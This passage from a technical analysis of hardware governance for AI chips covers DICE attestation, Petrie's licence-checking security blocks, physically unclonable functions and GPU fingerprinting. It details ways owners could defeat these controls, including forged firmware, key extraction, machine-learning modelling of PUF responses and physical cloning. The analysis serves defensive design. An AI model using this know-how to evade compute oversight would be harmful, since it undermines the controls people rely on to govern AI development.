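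The device permanently holds a Unique Device Secret, *U*. DICE hashes the first layer of changeable software, *L*₁, and combines the hash with *U* to get a new secret, *c*₁. It passes *c*₁ to that layer and blocks access to *U* until the next reset. The first layer then does the same for the second, and so on. If a MAC does the combining, the secrets are

*c*₁ = MAC(*U*, H(*L*₁)),
*c*₂ = MAC(*c*₁, H(*L*₂)),
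*c*₃ = MAC(*c*₂, H(*L*₃)).

Nvidia's GPUs derive their attestation key pairs on a similar principle. The Trusted Computing Group's *Symmetric Identity Based Device Attestation* (2020) covers the version with shared keys. The verifier computes the key the device should have if it runs the expected software, and the device must answer with a MAC under that key. Altering *L*₁ changes all three secrets, and the altered software cannot compute the correct ones because it has no access to *U*.

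This also limits what an attacker can do with forged firmware signatures. The chip might load the altered firmware, but that firmware would receive the wrong key and fail attestation. However, the group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* allows updates to DICE itself. The derived secrets do not reflect these updates, so the verifier has to trust them. If an elliptic-curve signature is all that authorises such an update, a forger can replace DICE and get the correct keys.

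DICE measures software only at start-up. Malware that breaks into a running layer later can use that layer's key without the verifier detecting it. El Defrawy and colleagues raise this objection to start-up measurements in general. Recovery is fairly easy, though, because the maker's repair changes the layer's hash and therefore its key. A thief who stole only the old key cannot compute the new one, and the verifier can stop accepting the old version.

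The 2020 specification also provides for delegating verification to another party. The derivation suggests that a maker could do this safely by keeping *U* and handing over only *c*₃ for one firmware version. The other party could then check or forge answers from that version, but not from any other.

### When the checking party has no public-key cryptography

*Attestation with Constrained Relying Party* (Moustafa, Niemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a small sensor that must check a phone before sending it health data. The sensor has no public-key cryptography and cannot judge the phone's software without help from an online service. It shares one secret key with the phone and another, *k*ᵥ, with the service, but can reach the service only through the phone.

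1. The sensor encrypts a nonce and an identifier for the phone with *k*ᵥ, and sends the result to the phone, which cannot read it.
2. The phone adds measurements of its own software, signs the package and forwards it to the service.
3. The service checks the signature and the measurements, and confirms that the signer is the phone that the sensor identified. It then encrypts its verdict with *k*ᵥ, together with the nonce and the identifier.
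4. The phone passes this back. The sensor decrypts it and accepts the verdict only if the nonce and the identifier match the ones it sent.

The encryption also reveals tampering, so the phone cannot change a bad verdict into a good one. The identifier prevents a compromised phone from using a clean phone's measurements. Moustafa and colleagues checked the protocol with ProVerif, an automated tool that looks for attacks on message exchanges. They fitted the sensor's part of the protocol into 6 kilobytes of code, whereas public-key cryptography typically needs several tens of kilobytes.

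The arrangement resembles that of a data centre, where messages to and from a GPU pass through a server that the owner controls. A small inspection device could use a similar protocol to check many GPUs, but it would have to trust the service's verdict. The protocol as a whole is also not quantum-resistant, because the phone still signs its measurements, and an attacker who could forge that signature could obtain a good verdict for altered software.

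### What carries over to AI chips

Microcontroller designers use MACs to save resources. In *Symmetric key algorithm based Initial Attestation*, a design for Arm's microcontroller firmware, Hu gives smaller code as the benefit and warns that the burden of managing keys can limit the design's use. A data-centre GPU already has the hardware for signatures, so it doesn't need the savings. The reason to switch it to MACs would be quantum resistance, and the switch would still add the burden of managing keys.

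The extra circuits would be tiny compared with a GPU, but the design does not transfer directly. VRASED's proofs apply to a processor with one core and one program counter, whereas a GPU has many cores working in parallel and far more firmware. VRASED would also be too slow, because attesting one gigabyte at the same rate would take about 33 hours. Dedicated hashing circuits would be much faster, but stopping one GPU for a measurement could still hold up all the others in a training run.

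A more practical option is to keep the key in a small security processor on the GPU. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes an open security chip design with a symmetric key manager that ties keys to software and works with a version of DICE. Designers could try to prove properties like VRASED's for such a processor. The proof would not cover the rest of the GPU's firmware, which the security processor would have to measure at start-up.

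The verifier also has to know the correct memory contents. This is easy for the operator of a thousand electricity meters, who chose the software and can keep a copy. A government checking somebody else's GPUs could get reference values for the maker's firmware, but the owner's programs are private and change constantly. A correct tag would therefore show that a genuine chip runs approved firmware, but not what the owner is computing on it.

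The greatest difference is that the attacker might be the governed GPU's owner, who has the chip and can take it to a laboratory for as long as necessary. El Defrawy and colleagues leave physical attacks out of their analysis, partly because they consider physical access improbable in places such as factories and inside medical implants. They suggest adding tamper-resistant coatings and metal meshes for more protection. If the GPU's owner extracts the key, any computer that has it can produce the correct tags, and none of VRASED's proofs apply because they assume that nobody can extract the key.

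## Usage licences checked with a shared secret

An owner who can forge the licences a chip needs to keep running can use it without permission. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes licensing as a way to pause AI development worldwide, lists forged licences as a key enforcement risk. O'Gara and colleagues compare a licence to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator gets another licence.

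Licensed chips are still only an idea. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes them as a proposal, and NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches.

James Petrie has published two designs for checking usage licences on AI chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) would add licensing to existing chips through a firmware update. This would be quick to introduce, but an attacker who forges the maker's signature on altered firmware could remove the licence check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) moves the check into thousands of small circuits spread across the chip and suggests that some of them use pre-shared secrets.

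### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie calls these circuits security blocks. Each does a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data in one of two directions, and stops when its licence runs out.

1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero. The allowance is the number of operations it may still perform.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce. A controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and sends them to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
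3. The authority makes a licence for each nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the licence against its own nonce. If the licence is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops.

The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. The controller and the network need little protection, since a licence altered in transit fails the check.

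The design is meant to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. A computation goes wrong if any part of the chip it relies on has stopped, so Petrie expects that an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them. With 10,000 blocks per chip, 10,000 chips contain 100 million blocks. Ansari agrees that this redundancy is the design's strength, but points out that the blocks lie exposed across the chip with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. He considers the technology plausible but says it has no working prototype.

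Ten thousand nonces of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes, but Petrie puts the output at only about 10 kilobytes. Petrie concedes that even this may worry operators of data centres with no internet connection about data leaking out. Inspecting the nonces would not reassure them much, because encrypted data looks the same as random numbers.

### The main design stores no secret

In Petrie's main design, each licence is an elliptic-curve signature over the nonce. The manufacturer builds the authority's public key into the circuit layout, where nobody can change it.

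Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up around 0.5% of an H100. Petrie bases the transistor count on a processor described in *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011), which handles a 163-bit curve. The 256-bit curves in common use today would need a larger circuit, but blocks twice the size would take up only about 1% of the chip.

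If someone broke the fixed key with a quantum computer, the authority could not replace it. Ansari cites an estimate that chip-level enforcement would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in 2027, the first chips would arrive between mid-2028 and 2031, and wide use would follow between mid-2032 and 2035, close to the 2035 cut-off in NIST's draft timetable. Petrie recognises the problem and recommends supplementing the main design with some blocks that use quantum-resistant signatures, some that use symmetric keys and some that use no cryptography, so that no single weakness unlocks the whole chip.

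### A 256-bit key in every block

The symmetric variant gives each block a 256-bit key *k*, which the authority also holds. The block stores it in antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage permanently changes from non-conducting to conducting. The licence for a nonce *n* is

*t* = AES-256(*k*, *n*).

AES encrypts 128 bits at a time, so one encryption covers the whole nonce. The hardware block does the same calculation and compares the results. The value *t* is a MAC, although Petrie calls it a signature.

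An owner who extracted *k* could write licences for the block. The owner could try to extract it by reading the antifuses or measuring the chip's power use while it runs AES. Petrie therefore specifies an AES circuit that resists such measurements, and a different key for each block so that one extracted key does not unlock many other blocks.

Unique keys create a large store for the authority to protect. For one million chips with 10,000 symmetric blocks each, it comes to

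10⁶ chips × 10⁴ blocks × 32 bytes = 320 gigabytes.

The block keys would still fit on an ordinary solid-state drive, but they would take up 10,000 times the 32 megabytes needed for one key per chip. The authority could instead compute them all from a single master key, but then a thief would need to steal only that key. Under the signature design, the authority needs only one private key, or one for each batch of chips.

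The authority can't lock the key store in a vault either, because it constantly needs the keys to issue licences. Petrie assumes two licences per block per day, which for this fleet means 20 billion a day, or about 230,000 a second, and each requires that block's key. The manufacturer also has to write ten billion different keys into the chips and send the authority a copy of each, whereas the public key used with signatures is part of the circuit layout.

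The AES circuits should take up little of an AI chip. Petrie gives the area of a protected AES circuit as 20 square micrometres on a 40-nanometre manufacturing process, but this looks like a mistake. Lan, an engineer at Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research, reports 1,800 square micrometres for an unusually compact circuit on a process of the same size. Ten thousand of those would cover 18 square millimetres, roughly 2% of a large AI chip, and a modern process would make them several times smaller. Protecting them against power measurements would add back some of that area.

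### A licence made of secret bits

Petrie's third variant would remain secure even if AES were broken. Each block holds 10,000 random bits in antifuses, and the authority has a copy. The nonce selects 50 positions, and the bits at those positions form a valid licence. A physically unclonable function could supply the bits instead of antifuses.

Banks use the same idea when they ask a customer for the second, third and sixth letters of a password. Aspinall and Just explain in *Give Me Letters 2, 3 and 6!* that an eavesdropper then can't learn the whole secret in a single step. But each answer reveals part of it. Mourouzis, Wojcik and Komninos (2016) calculate in *On The Security Evaluation of Partial Password Implementations* that someone who has watched seven logins has a better than 70% chance of knowing all of an eight-character password if each login asks for three characters. They also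 point out that the bank can't protect the password by storing only a hash of it, because the bank has to check individual letters. The licensing authority likewise has to store the actual bits, which would take up 12.5 terabytes if all the blocks in the fleet used this variant.

| Variant | What each block stores | What a licence is | What the authority keeps secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve signature | Public key | Signature over the nonce | One private key, or one per batch |
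| AES-256 | Its own 256-bit key | The nonce encrypted with that key | 320 gigabytes |
| Secret bits | Its own 10,000 bits | The 50 bits that the nonce selects | 12.5 terabytes |

To limit how much the licences reveal, Petrie makes each one last a month and allows for about 100 over five years. Together they would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. Petrie reasons that a forger would then know 25 of the 50 bits in a new challenge and would need about 2²⁵ guesses for the rest. At one guess per second, this would take about a year.

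This estimate makes two simplifications, one that overstates the forger's average time and one that understates it. The first is to assume exactly 25 unknown bits on every try, when the number varies if each try gets a fresh nonce. A nonce with 20 unknown bits gives the forger a chance of about one in a million, while one with 30 gives about one in a billion, so nonces with fewer unknown bits contribute far more to the average chance. For each position, the forger knows the bit with probability ½ and otherwise guesses it correctly with probability ½, so the chance of getting it right is ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾. The chance for all 50 is (¾)⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million, and the average time falls to 20 days.

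Second, successive licences overlap. The first reveals 50 new bits, but about 20 of the 50 in the hundredth have already appeared. After 100 licences, the forger can expect to know

1 − (1 − 50/10,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

of the bits. The chance of getting any one position right is then about 0.697, and 0.697⁵⁰ is about one in 68 million. This raises the average time to 2.2 years.

Only the first row of the table below is Petrie's own estimate. The others are arithmetic from his parameters, at one try per second.

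| Assumptions | Bits known | Chance per try | Average time to forge a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 licences, always 25 unknown bits | 50% | 1 in 34 million | About 1 year |
| 100 licences, fresh nonces, no overlap | 50% | 1 in 1.8 million | 20 days |
| 100 licences, fresh nonces, overlap | 39% | 1 in 68 million | 2.2 years |
| 260 licences, fresh nonces, overlap | 73% | 1 in 1,500 | 25 minutes |

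Petrie adds a one-second delay to generating a nonce and another to checking a licence. If each try incurs both, all the times double.

A forged licence allows one month of computing. Spending 2.2 years to forge one is not worthwhile, but a forger who needed only 20 days could keep a block running indefinitely. Petrie's estimate is therefore conservative for 100 licences. The last row is more worrying, because a block loses its allowance whenever the chip loses power, and a chip that restarts once a week would need about 260 licences in five years. Petrie assumes that restarts are infrequent, but the authority would have to enforce this by refusing further licences, even to an honest owner with an unreliable power supply.

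Repeating the same nonce after a failed try would stop the forger from waiting for a favourable one. Mourouzis and colleagues describe password systems that work this way. However, a security block would have to store the nonce in non-volatile memory, or the owner could get a new one by switching the chip off and on.

The same 10,000 bits would protect much better if they were split into 100 separate passwords of 100 bits each. The authority would reveal one password per licence, and a forger would have one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of guessing the next. The block would have to record permanently which passwords it has accepted. Petrie proposes a counter for this purpose in blocks without a random number generator, but cautions that an attacker may be able to disable the voltage source that writes to the antifuses, in which case the block might accept an old password again. Checking random positions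 avoids that risk, but the secret becomes less secure as licences reveal more of its bits.

*Better than BiBa* (Reyzin and Reyzin, 2002) describes a similarly structured signature scheme whose checking circuit holds no secret. Each signature reveals some of a set of secret strings, and the verifier stores only a hash of each string. The strings are too long to guess, so a forger succeeds only if earlier signatures have revealed every string the new one needs. With Petrie's numbers, the chance of this is at most (½)⁵⁰ per try, so a forgery would take about 36 million years at one try per second. But the block would need a hashing circuit, so it would depend on cryptography again. With 80-bit strings, the length the paper suggests, it would also need at least 100 kilobytes of memory instead of 1.25.

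### What a mixture of blocks gains

An attacker who forged elliptic-curve signatures with a quantum computer would still have to defeat the symmetric blocks to use the whole chip, and a thief with the symmetric keys would still have to forge signatures. But if the symmetric blocks guarded only a tenth of the chip, a forger might run programs on the rest. Petrie wants several blocks on every path that data can take. For the mixture to work, each path would need at least one block of each kind.

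Mixing signature and symmetric blocks also gives the authority more sets of keys that it must not lose. A chip needs valid licences for all its blocks, so destroying any one set of keys would disable the fleet. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places and proposes that several parties jointly control the keys. Each backup for the signature blocks is a copy of one short private key, but each backup for the symmetric blocks is another copy of the whole key database that somebody could steal.

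## Physically unclonable functions

Petrie's symmetric blocks store their keys in antifuses, which keep their bits when the chip is off. An owner could switch the chip off, open it and take as long as necessary to scan the bits. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or measurement whose output depends on random manufacturing variation in one particular chip. The chip takes the measurement when it needs the secret and erases the result afterwards, so there is no stored key to scan.

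Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, define a PUF as a partly disordered physical system that returns a response to each challenge. Nobody, including the manufacturer, should be able to build a second system with the same disorder. Engineers use the word for three quite different devices:

- A weak PUF has very few challenges, often just one, and regenerates the same key every time. The key stays inside the chip.
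- A strong PUF accepts an enormous number of challenges and gives its responses to outsiders. Even someone who can question it freely for weeks should be unable to record all the responses or predict new ones.
- A PUF enclosure is a housing around the chip. The chip computes a key from measurements of the housing, and breaking in changes the measurements and so destroys the key.

"Weak" and "strong" refer to the number of challenges, and a weak PUF can be the safer choice.

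A PUF is a way to hold a secret, so it is not itself an alternative to signatures. A chip can use the key from a weak PUF as the *k* in a MAC, which still requires a key database, or compute a private signing key from it. A strong PUF can work without a MAC or a signature because its response is the proof, but the verifier must know the correct response in advance.

### A key from memory cells

The most common weak PUF uses SRAM, a fast type of memory found in nearly all digital chips. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues describe how it works in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*. Each SRAM cell stores one bit in a loop of two inverters, circuits that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. When the power comes on, the loop settles on one of the two values. Tiny differences between the transistors make most cells return to the same value each time, and the pattern across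 thousands of cells differs from chip to chip. Manufacturers like this PUF because the cells already exist in their chips and behave predictably over a wide range of temperatures.

Some cells are almost evenly balanced, so their values change from one startup to the next. A single wrong bit in a key gives a completely different MAC, so the chip has to correct these errors. It can do this by spreading each key bit over several cells.

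1. At enrolment, the chip picks a random key bit, say 1, and repeats it five times: 11111.
2. Five SRAM cells start up as 01101. The chip adds the two strings bit by bit without carrying and stores the result, 10010, as "helper data".
3. At a later start, the third cell flips and the cells read 01001. Adding the helper data gives 11011.
4. Most of these bits are 1, so the chip recovers the key bit 1.

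Five cells are too few if the cells are noisy. The table shows the failure rates for a 256-bit key if each cell independently has a 10% chance of flipping.

| Cells per key bit | Chance that one key bit is wrong | Chance that the whole key is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86% | 89% |
| 15 | 0.0034% | 0.86% |
| 25 | 0.000016% | 0.004% |

With 25 cells per bit, the chip would fail to recover its key about once in 24,000 starts, and the whole key would need 6,400 cells, or 800 bytes of memory. More efficient codes need fewer cells.

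The helper data sits in ordinary memory, so an attacker may read it. In the example, 10010 means that the cells started as 01101 if the key bit is 1, or as 10010 if it is 0. If cells are equally likely to start as 0 or 1, the attacker learns nothing about the key bit. But if 60% of cells start as 1, 01101 is more likely than 10010 because it has more 1s, and the attacker can guess with 60% confidence that the key bit is 1. A designer has to measure and compensate for this bias.

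### A race between two signals

The best-known strong PUF is the arbiter PUF. Two signals start together and race through a series of stages. Each bit of the challenge determines whether the signals go straight through one stage (0) or swap paths (1). At the end, a circuit called the arbiter outputs 1 if the signal on the upper path arrives first and 0 if the lower one does.

For example, a circuit might have only two stages. In the first, going straight gives the upper path a lead of 3 picoseconds, while swapping puts it 2 picoseconds behind. In the second, going straight adds 1 picosecond to the lead, while swapping reverses the lead and then adds 2. Challenges 00 and 11 both leave the upper path 4 picoseconds ahead, so the response is 1. Challenges 01 and 10 leave it 1 picosecond behind, so the response is 0. Another chip of the same design has slightly different delays and gives different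 responses.

A circuit with 64 stages has 2⁶⁴ challenges, far too many to record, yet the circuit itself is simple. Its response to any challenge is 1 if

*w*₁Φ₁ + *w*₂Φ₂ + … + *w*₆₄Φ₆₄ + *w*₆₅ > 0,

where each Φ is +1 or −1 and anyone can compute it from the challenge. The only secrets are the 65 numbers *w*, which describe the chip's delays.

Noise can change the outcome of a close race. Rührmair and colleagues cite measurements in which a 45 °C change in temperature altered 4.57% of the responses and a 2% change in voltage altered 2.16%.

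### Authentication from a list

A verifier can use a strong PUF without any key or cipher on the chip. The verifier needs a list of challenge-response pairs, each containing a challenge and the chip's response to it at enrolment.

1. Before the chip leaves the factory, the maker sends it random challenges and records the responses.
2. To check the chip later, the verifier sends a challenge from the list.
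3. The verifier compares the answer with the recorded response and accepts a limited number of wrong bits.
4. It deletes the pair and never uses it again.

Tolerating errors barely helps someone who is guessing. If the verifier accepts up to 64 wrong bits in a 256-bit response, a random guess has about a 1 in 4 × 10¹⁵ chance of passing.

Each challenge-response pair can be used for only one check, because the owner's server relays the messages and can record the answer. Hourly checks for ten years would therefore use 87,600 pairs. With 64-bit challenges and 256-bit responses, the list takes up 3.5 megabytes per chip, or 3.5 terabytes for the fleet of a million. Collecting the responses would take 22 seconds per chip at a million response bits per second.

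When the verifier has used all its challenge-response pairs, somebody has to collect more. By then the chip is in a foreign data centre, and the owner's server would see every new response on its way to the verifier. The chip could encrypt the responses, but if it has a key for that, it could use the key to compute a message authentication code (MAC) and wouldn't need the pairs.

The list also has to stay secret. Anyone with a copy can answer the remaining challenges from an ordinary computer, as they could with a stolen key database. Three verifiers could each have their own list for the same chip, so none could forge answers to the others' challenges.

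Some makers replace the list with a model. *The Gap Between Promise and Reality* (Becker, 2015) examined commercial PUF tags that cost a few cents each and are meant to protect medicines and luxury goods from counterfeiting. Each tag stores its own delay values in encrypted form. A verifier with the decryption key can compute the correct response to any challenge, so it doesn't need a list that could run out. But Becker points out that this verifier can also make a software clone of the tag. The delay values therefore serve as a pre-shared key.

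### Predicting the responses

An attacker can work out the delays without help from the maker. Rührmair and colleagues used machine learning to fit the 65 numbers that describe the delays to recorded challenge-response pairs. For a simulated 64-stage arbiter PUF, 2,555 pairs were enough to predict 99% of new responses, and 18,050 pairs gave 99.9%. Fitting the larger set took 0.6 seconds on a computer worth less than €1,000. When the temperature changes, a real circuit gives a different response to the same challenge more often than these predictions were wrong.

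Designers had already tried to make prediction harder by combining several arbiter circuits. In an XOR arbiter PUF, the response is 1 if an odd number of the circuits output 1. Rührmair and colleagues predicted the responses of a six-circuit combination with 99% accuracy, but needed 200,000 challenge-response pairs and 31 hours of computing. The computing time rose so steeply with each added circuit that larger combinations looked safe. But larger combinations are less stable, because noise in any one circuit can change the response.

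Becker showed that an attacker can exploit this instability. If a response varies when the attacker repeats the challenge, the race in at least one of the circuits is close. With this information, the attacker can model the circuits one at a time, and the number of pairs needed grows only in proportion to the number of circuits. Two million pairs were enough to model a simulated combination of 32 circuits, whose responses were repeatable only 64% of the time. The PUF therefore became too unreliable for authentication before it had enough circuits to resist modelling.

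Becker's attack on the commercial tags was simpler and required fewer resources. It took 1,024 challenge-response pairs, which the tag reader collected in less than 0.2 seconds, and about 40 seconds of computing on a laptop. The model was 85.8% accurate, close to the 87.5% rate at which a genuine tag repeated its own responses. Becker loaded the model onto a programmable card that cost less than $25, and the vendor's software accepted the card as genuine.

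In response to these attacks, *The Interpose PUF* (2019) describes a design in which the output of one XOR arbiter PUF becomes an extra challenge bit in the middle of another. An attacker who sees only the original challenge doesn't know this bit. In *Splitting the Interpose PUF* (2020), Wisiol, Mühl and colleagues modeled the two parts separately and reached more than 95% accuracy against simulated designs with up to eight circuits in each part. The hardest cases took up to 750 million challenge-response pairs and between one and eight weeks of computing. But at a million responses per second, an attacker with access to the chip could collect 750 million pairs in 12.5 minutes.

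| Attack | Target | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rührmair and colleagues | Arbiter PUF, 64 stages (simulated) | 18,050 | 99.9% |
| Rührmair and colleagues | XOR of 6 circuits, 64 stages (simulated) | 200,000 | 99% |
| Becker | Commercial tag | 1,024 | 85.8% |
| Becker | XOR of 8 circuits, 128 stages (simulated) | 300,000 | 95.3% |
| Becker | XOR of 32 circuits, 128 stages (simulated) | 2 million | 83.6% |
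| Wisiol and colleagues | Interpose PUF, 8 + 8 circuits, 64-bit challenges (simulated) | Up to 300 million | Above 95% |

Most of these results come from simulations, but Becker's tags were real products, and *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data* reports successful attacks using data from physical chips.

Another reply was to remove the instability that Becker exploited. Wisiol, Graebnitz and colleagues proved that a chip could make a large XOR arbiter PUF stable by running each circuit many times and taking a majority vote. They knew of no efficient attack on this design. *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023) described an attack that works even if every response is perfectly stable. The attacker makes small changes to a challenge and observes which ones change the response. A chip sold in 2027 with a strong PUF would have to withstand any further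 attacks that researchers found during its working life.

### Limiting what the owner can ask

These attacks require enough challenge-response pairs, and some also require the attacker to choose or repeat challenges. A "controlled PUF" surrounds a strong PUF with circuits that restrict access to it. Rührmair and colleagues say that if the chip hashes the responses before releasing them, their attack fails unless the attacker can probe the signals inside the chip. But hashing only works if the responses are exact, so the chip must first correct any errors in them. A chip with error correction and a hash function already has most of what it needs to run HMAC with a key from a weak PUF.

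A lockdown protocol also restricts access. The chip responds only to a verifier that has proved its identity, so the owner sees only the challenge-response pairs that the verifier requests. In the hourly scheme, the owner would still see 256 new response bits every hour, or about 200,000 in 33 days, which is enough for the 2010 attack on a combination of six noise-free circuits. Rührmair and colleagues found that the attack needs three to four times as much training data when the data contains errors, so a real circuit of this size might resist it for three or four months.

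Larger combinations resist attack much better. According to *A New Security Boundary of Component Differentially Challenged XOR PUFs* (2022), attackers could predict 64-bit XOR PUFs with up to nine circuits at about 98% accuracy, but no published attack using 100 million challenge-response pairs had broken larger ones behind a lockdown protocol. The hourly scheme would take 45 years to reveal that many pairs. The lockdown also prevents an owner from repeating or choosing challenges, which Becker's attack and the 2023 attack require. This is the best argument for using a strong PUF in an AI chip, but it assumes the owner cannot bypass the lockdown circuits.

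An AI chip probably doesn't need a strong PUF. Strong PUFs are attractive for tags that cost a few cents and have no room for cryptographic circuits. A data-centre GPU already has those circuits, so it could take a key from a weak PUF and use it with HMAC or AES. Prediction attacks don't work on a weak PUF made of SRAM cells because each cell settles almost independently of its neighbours.

### Copying an SRAM PUF

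Attackers can target the memory cells directly. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) used a focused ion beam, a tool that can cut and rewire circuits on a chip, to make a physical clone of their own trial SRAM PUF. The clone gave the same response as the original when challenged. A clone only has to start up with the same bits, so they did not have to reproduce the random variation in the original transistors.

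An attacker who only wants the key doesn't need a physical clone. In their later review, Helfmeier and colleagues show an image of the start-up bits in a microcontroller's memory, which they made with an infrared laser. The microcontroller had 180-nanometre features, far larger than those of an AI chip, so the image doesn't show that the same method would work on a GPU. Helfmeier and colleagues also question the more general claim, often made by manufacturers, that PUFs are tamper-evident. They found that this property was "generally assumed and seldom verified", and they report that researchers had removed as much as 99% of a chip's thickness without changing its SRAM response.

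*Feasibly clonable functions* (2013) concludes that SRAM PUFs are only marginally more secure than conventional key storage. They force the attacker to work on a powered chip, because the key does not exist when the power is off. But once the chip regenerates the key, the key sits in registers and travels along wires like any other, and an attacker may be able to read it there.

A PUF is "unclonable" in the sense that a manufacturer cannot reproduce it by repeating the same production process. An attacker may still be able to build a software model of an arbiter PUF or make an edited copy of an SRAM PUF. For chip governance, how hard it is to extract the secret matters more than whether anyone can reproduce the variation behind it.

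### Are PUFs quantum-resistant?

The usual argument is that PUFs resist Shor's algorithm because they rely on physics instead of factoring or elliptic curves. Rührmair and colleagues say that protocols based on strong PUFs can avoid the standard assumptions about these problems, but that they then rest on other physical and computational assumptions.

A weak PUF does not itself protect against a quantum computer, so quantum resistance depends on how the chip uses the key. An elliptic-curve signing key computed from an SRAM PUF is as vulnerable to Shor's algorithm as any other elliptic-curve key. If the chip instead uses the same PUF to produce a 256-bit key for HMAC, the scheme is as quantum-resistant as HMAC, provided that the start-up bits are random enough and the owner cannot read them.

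A strong PUF relies on the computational assumption that nobody can predict new responses from old ones. Attacks using ordinary computers have already disproved this for many arbiter designs, so avoiding Shor's algorithm does not make a design secure. Proving the assumption for the surviving designs seems out of reach, for a reason that Wisiol and colleagues give without a formal proof. Someone who guesses all of a circuit's delays can quickly check the guess against recorded challenge-response pairs. Proving that no fast method can find the correct delays would therefore seem to settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly.

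Block ciphers and hash functions have no such proof either, but people trust them because years of attacks have failed. Arbiter PUFs have a much worse record of resisting attacks. A design that an attacker can break with a laptop cannot be quantum-resistant, because a quantum computer can also run any ordinary attack.

A list of responses would be secure against any computer, however powerful, if every response bit were independent of the others. The responses of a 64-stage arbiter PUF are not independent, because they all depend on the same 65 numbers. SRAM cells come much closer to independence, but ten years of hourly 256-bit answers would use up 22.4 million cells, or 2.8 megabytes of memory. The security would then depend entirely on keeping the owner from reading the cells.

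### Enclosures that hold the key

A physically unclonable function (PUF) enclosure is meant to make the secret depend on the physical barrier around the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called flexHEG, which seals each AI chip in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that monitors the chip's work and signs claims about it. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the signing key and can also be set to disable the chip permanently.

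*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers several kinds of enclosure. In the PUF version, a conductive mesh runs through the walls, and the device computes its key from the mesh's electrical properties. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes these properties, so the device can no longer compute the key and cannot sign attestations or decrypt important data. Petrie and Aarne want the signatures to be quantum-resistant if possible, so in this proposal the PUF protects a signing key rather than replacing signatures.

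The PUF version does not need a battery. Enclosures with active sensors need power even when the chip is unplugged, or an attacker could open them unnoticed. Petrie and Aarne list three limitations of the PUF version:

- Computing the key might take seconds, which may be too slow to respond to some attacks. Active sensors can respond in milliseconds, so a designer might need both.
- Losing the key stops a chip from working only if the chip needs the key to decrypt something essential, such as its firmware. An attacker who obtained the decrypted firmware once could use it on every chip, and a single dishonest employee of the maker could leak it.
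- The device has to read the mesh to compute the key, which puts secret data on wires and in registers. An attacker may be able to read it there with tiny probes or a laser.

A strong PUF that could generate many keys would not fully solve the last problem, because decrypting stored data requires the same key each time. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the parts so that nobody can reach the sensitive wires without first destroying the mesh.

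The first two limitations matter less for location checks than for usage licences, because a missing answer to a location check is warning enough. Petrie and Aarne say that to stop a chip from working, the enclosure has to disable the hardware before an attacker can get around the checks.

Error correction can also hide tampering. The device must recover its key despite heat, vibration and ageing, but lose it when somebody drills a hole. In the earlier example with 25 cells per key bit, the chip recovers each bit even if 12 of its cells change. A mesh with the same code would keep its key if an attacker disturbed fewer than half of the readings for each bit. Helfmeier and colleagues make the same objection to SRAM PUFs, which become less tamper-evident as manufacturers make them more robust.

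The enclosure also has to let out a lot of heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200 according to Petrie and Aarne. A barrier between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well, while a larger enclosure needs some way for air or liquid to carry the heat out. Enclosing several chips together is easier to engineer, but one break-in then gives access to all of them, and repairs are difficult if nobody may open the box.

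Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG to withstand states with strong motives to break it. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, and no public report of anyone breaking them. They still think that a nation-state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

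## Identifying GPUs by their manufacturing differences

Makers have to design a PUF enclosure and fit it around the chip at the factory. Two studies from 2026 instead tried to identify unmodified GPUs by running programs that measure how each one behaves. In *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022) measured GPUs at five large computing centres and found that performance varied by 8% on average, and by up to 22%, among GPUs of the same model in the same cluster. If some of these differences are stable, a verifier could use them to recognise a chip that has no stored key for its owner to extract.

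### A race to a shared counter

Tee and Happel propose using measurements of a GPU's manufacturing differences instead of a key in location checks. Their scheme works like the challenge-response list of a strong PUF, but a fingerprinting program replaces the special circuit. The challenges are single-use random numbers called seeds. The maker registers the program's results before the GPU goes on sale, and the verifier later checks both the answer and how long it took.

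The program makes the GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the groups of cores that do its computing, race to update a shared counter. An H200 has 132 of them. In each round, one thread on each multiprocessor waits for a time that depends on the seed, then reads the counter and adds one to it. The number it reads shows how many other threads reached the counter before it.

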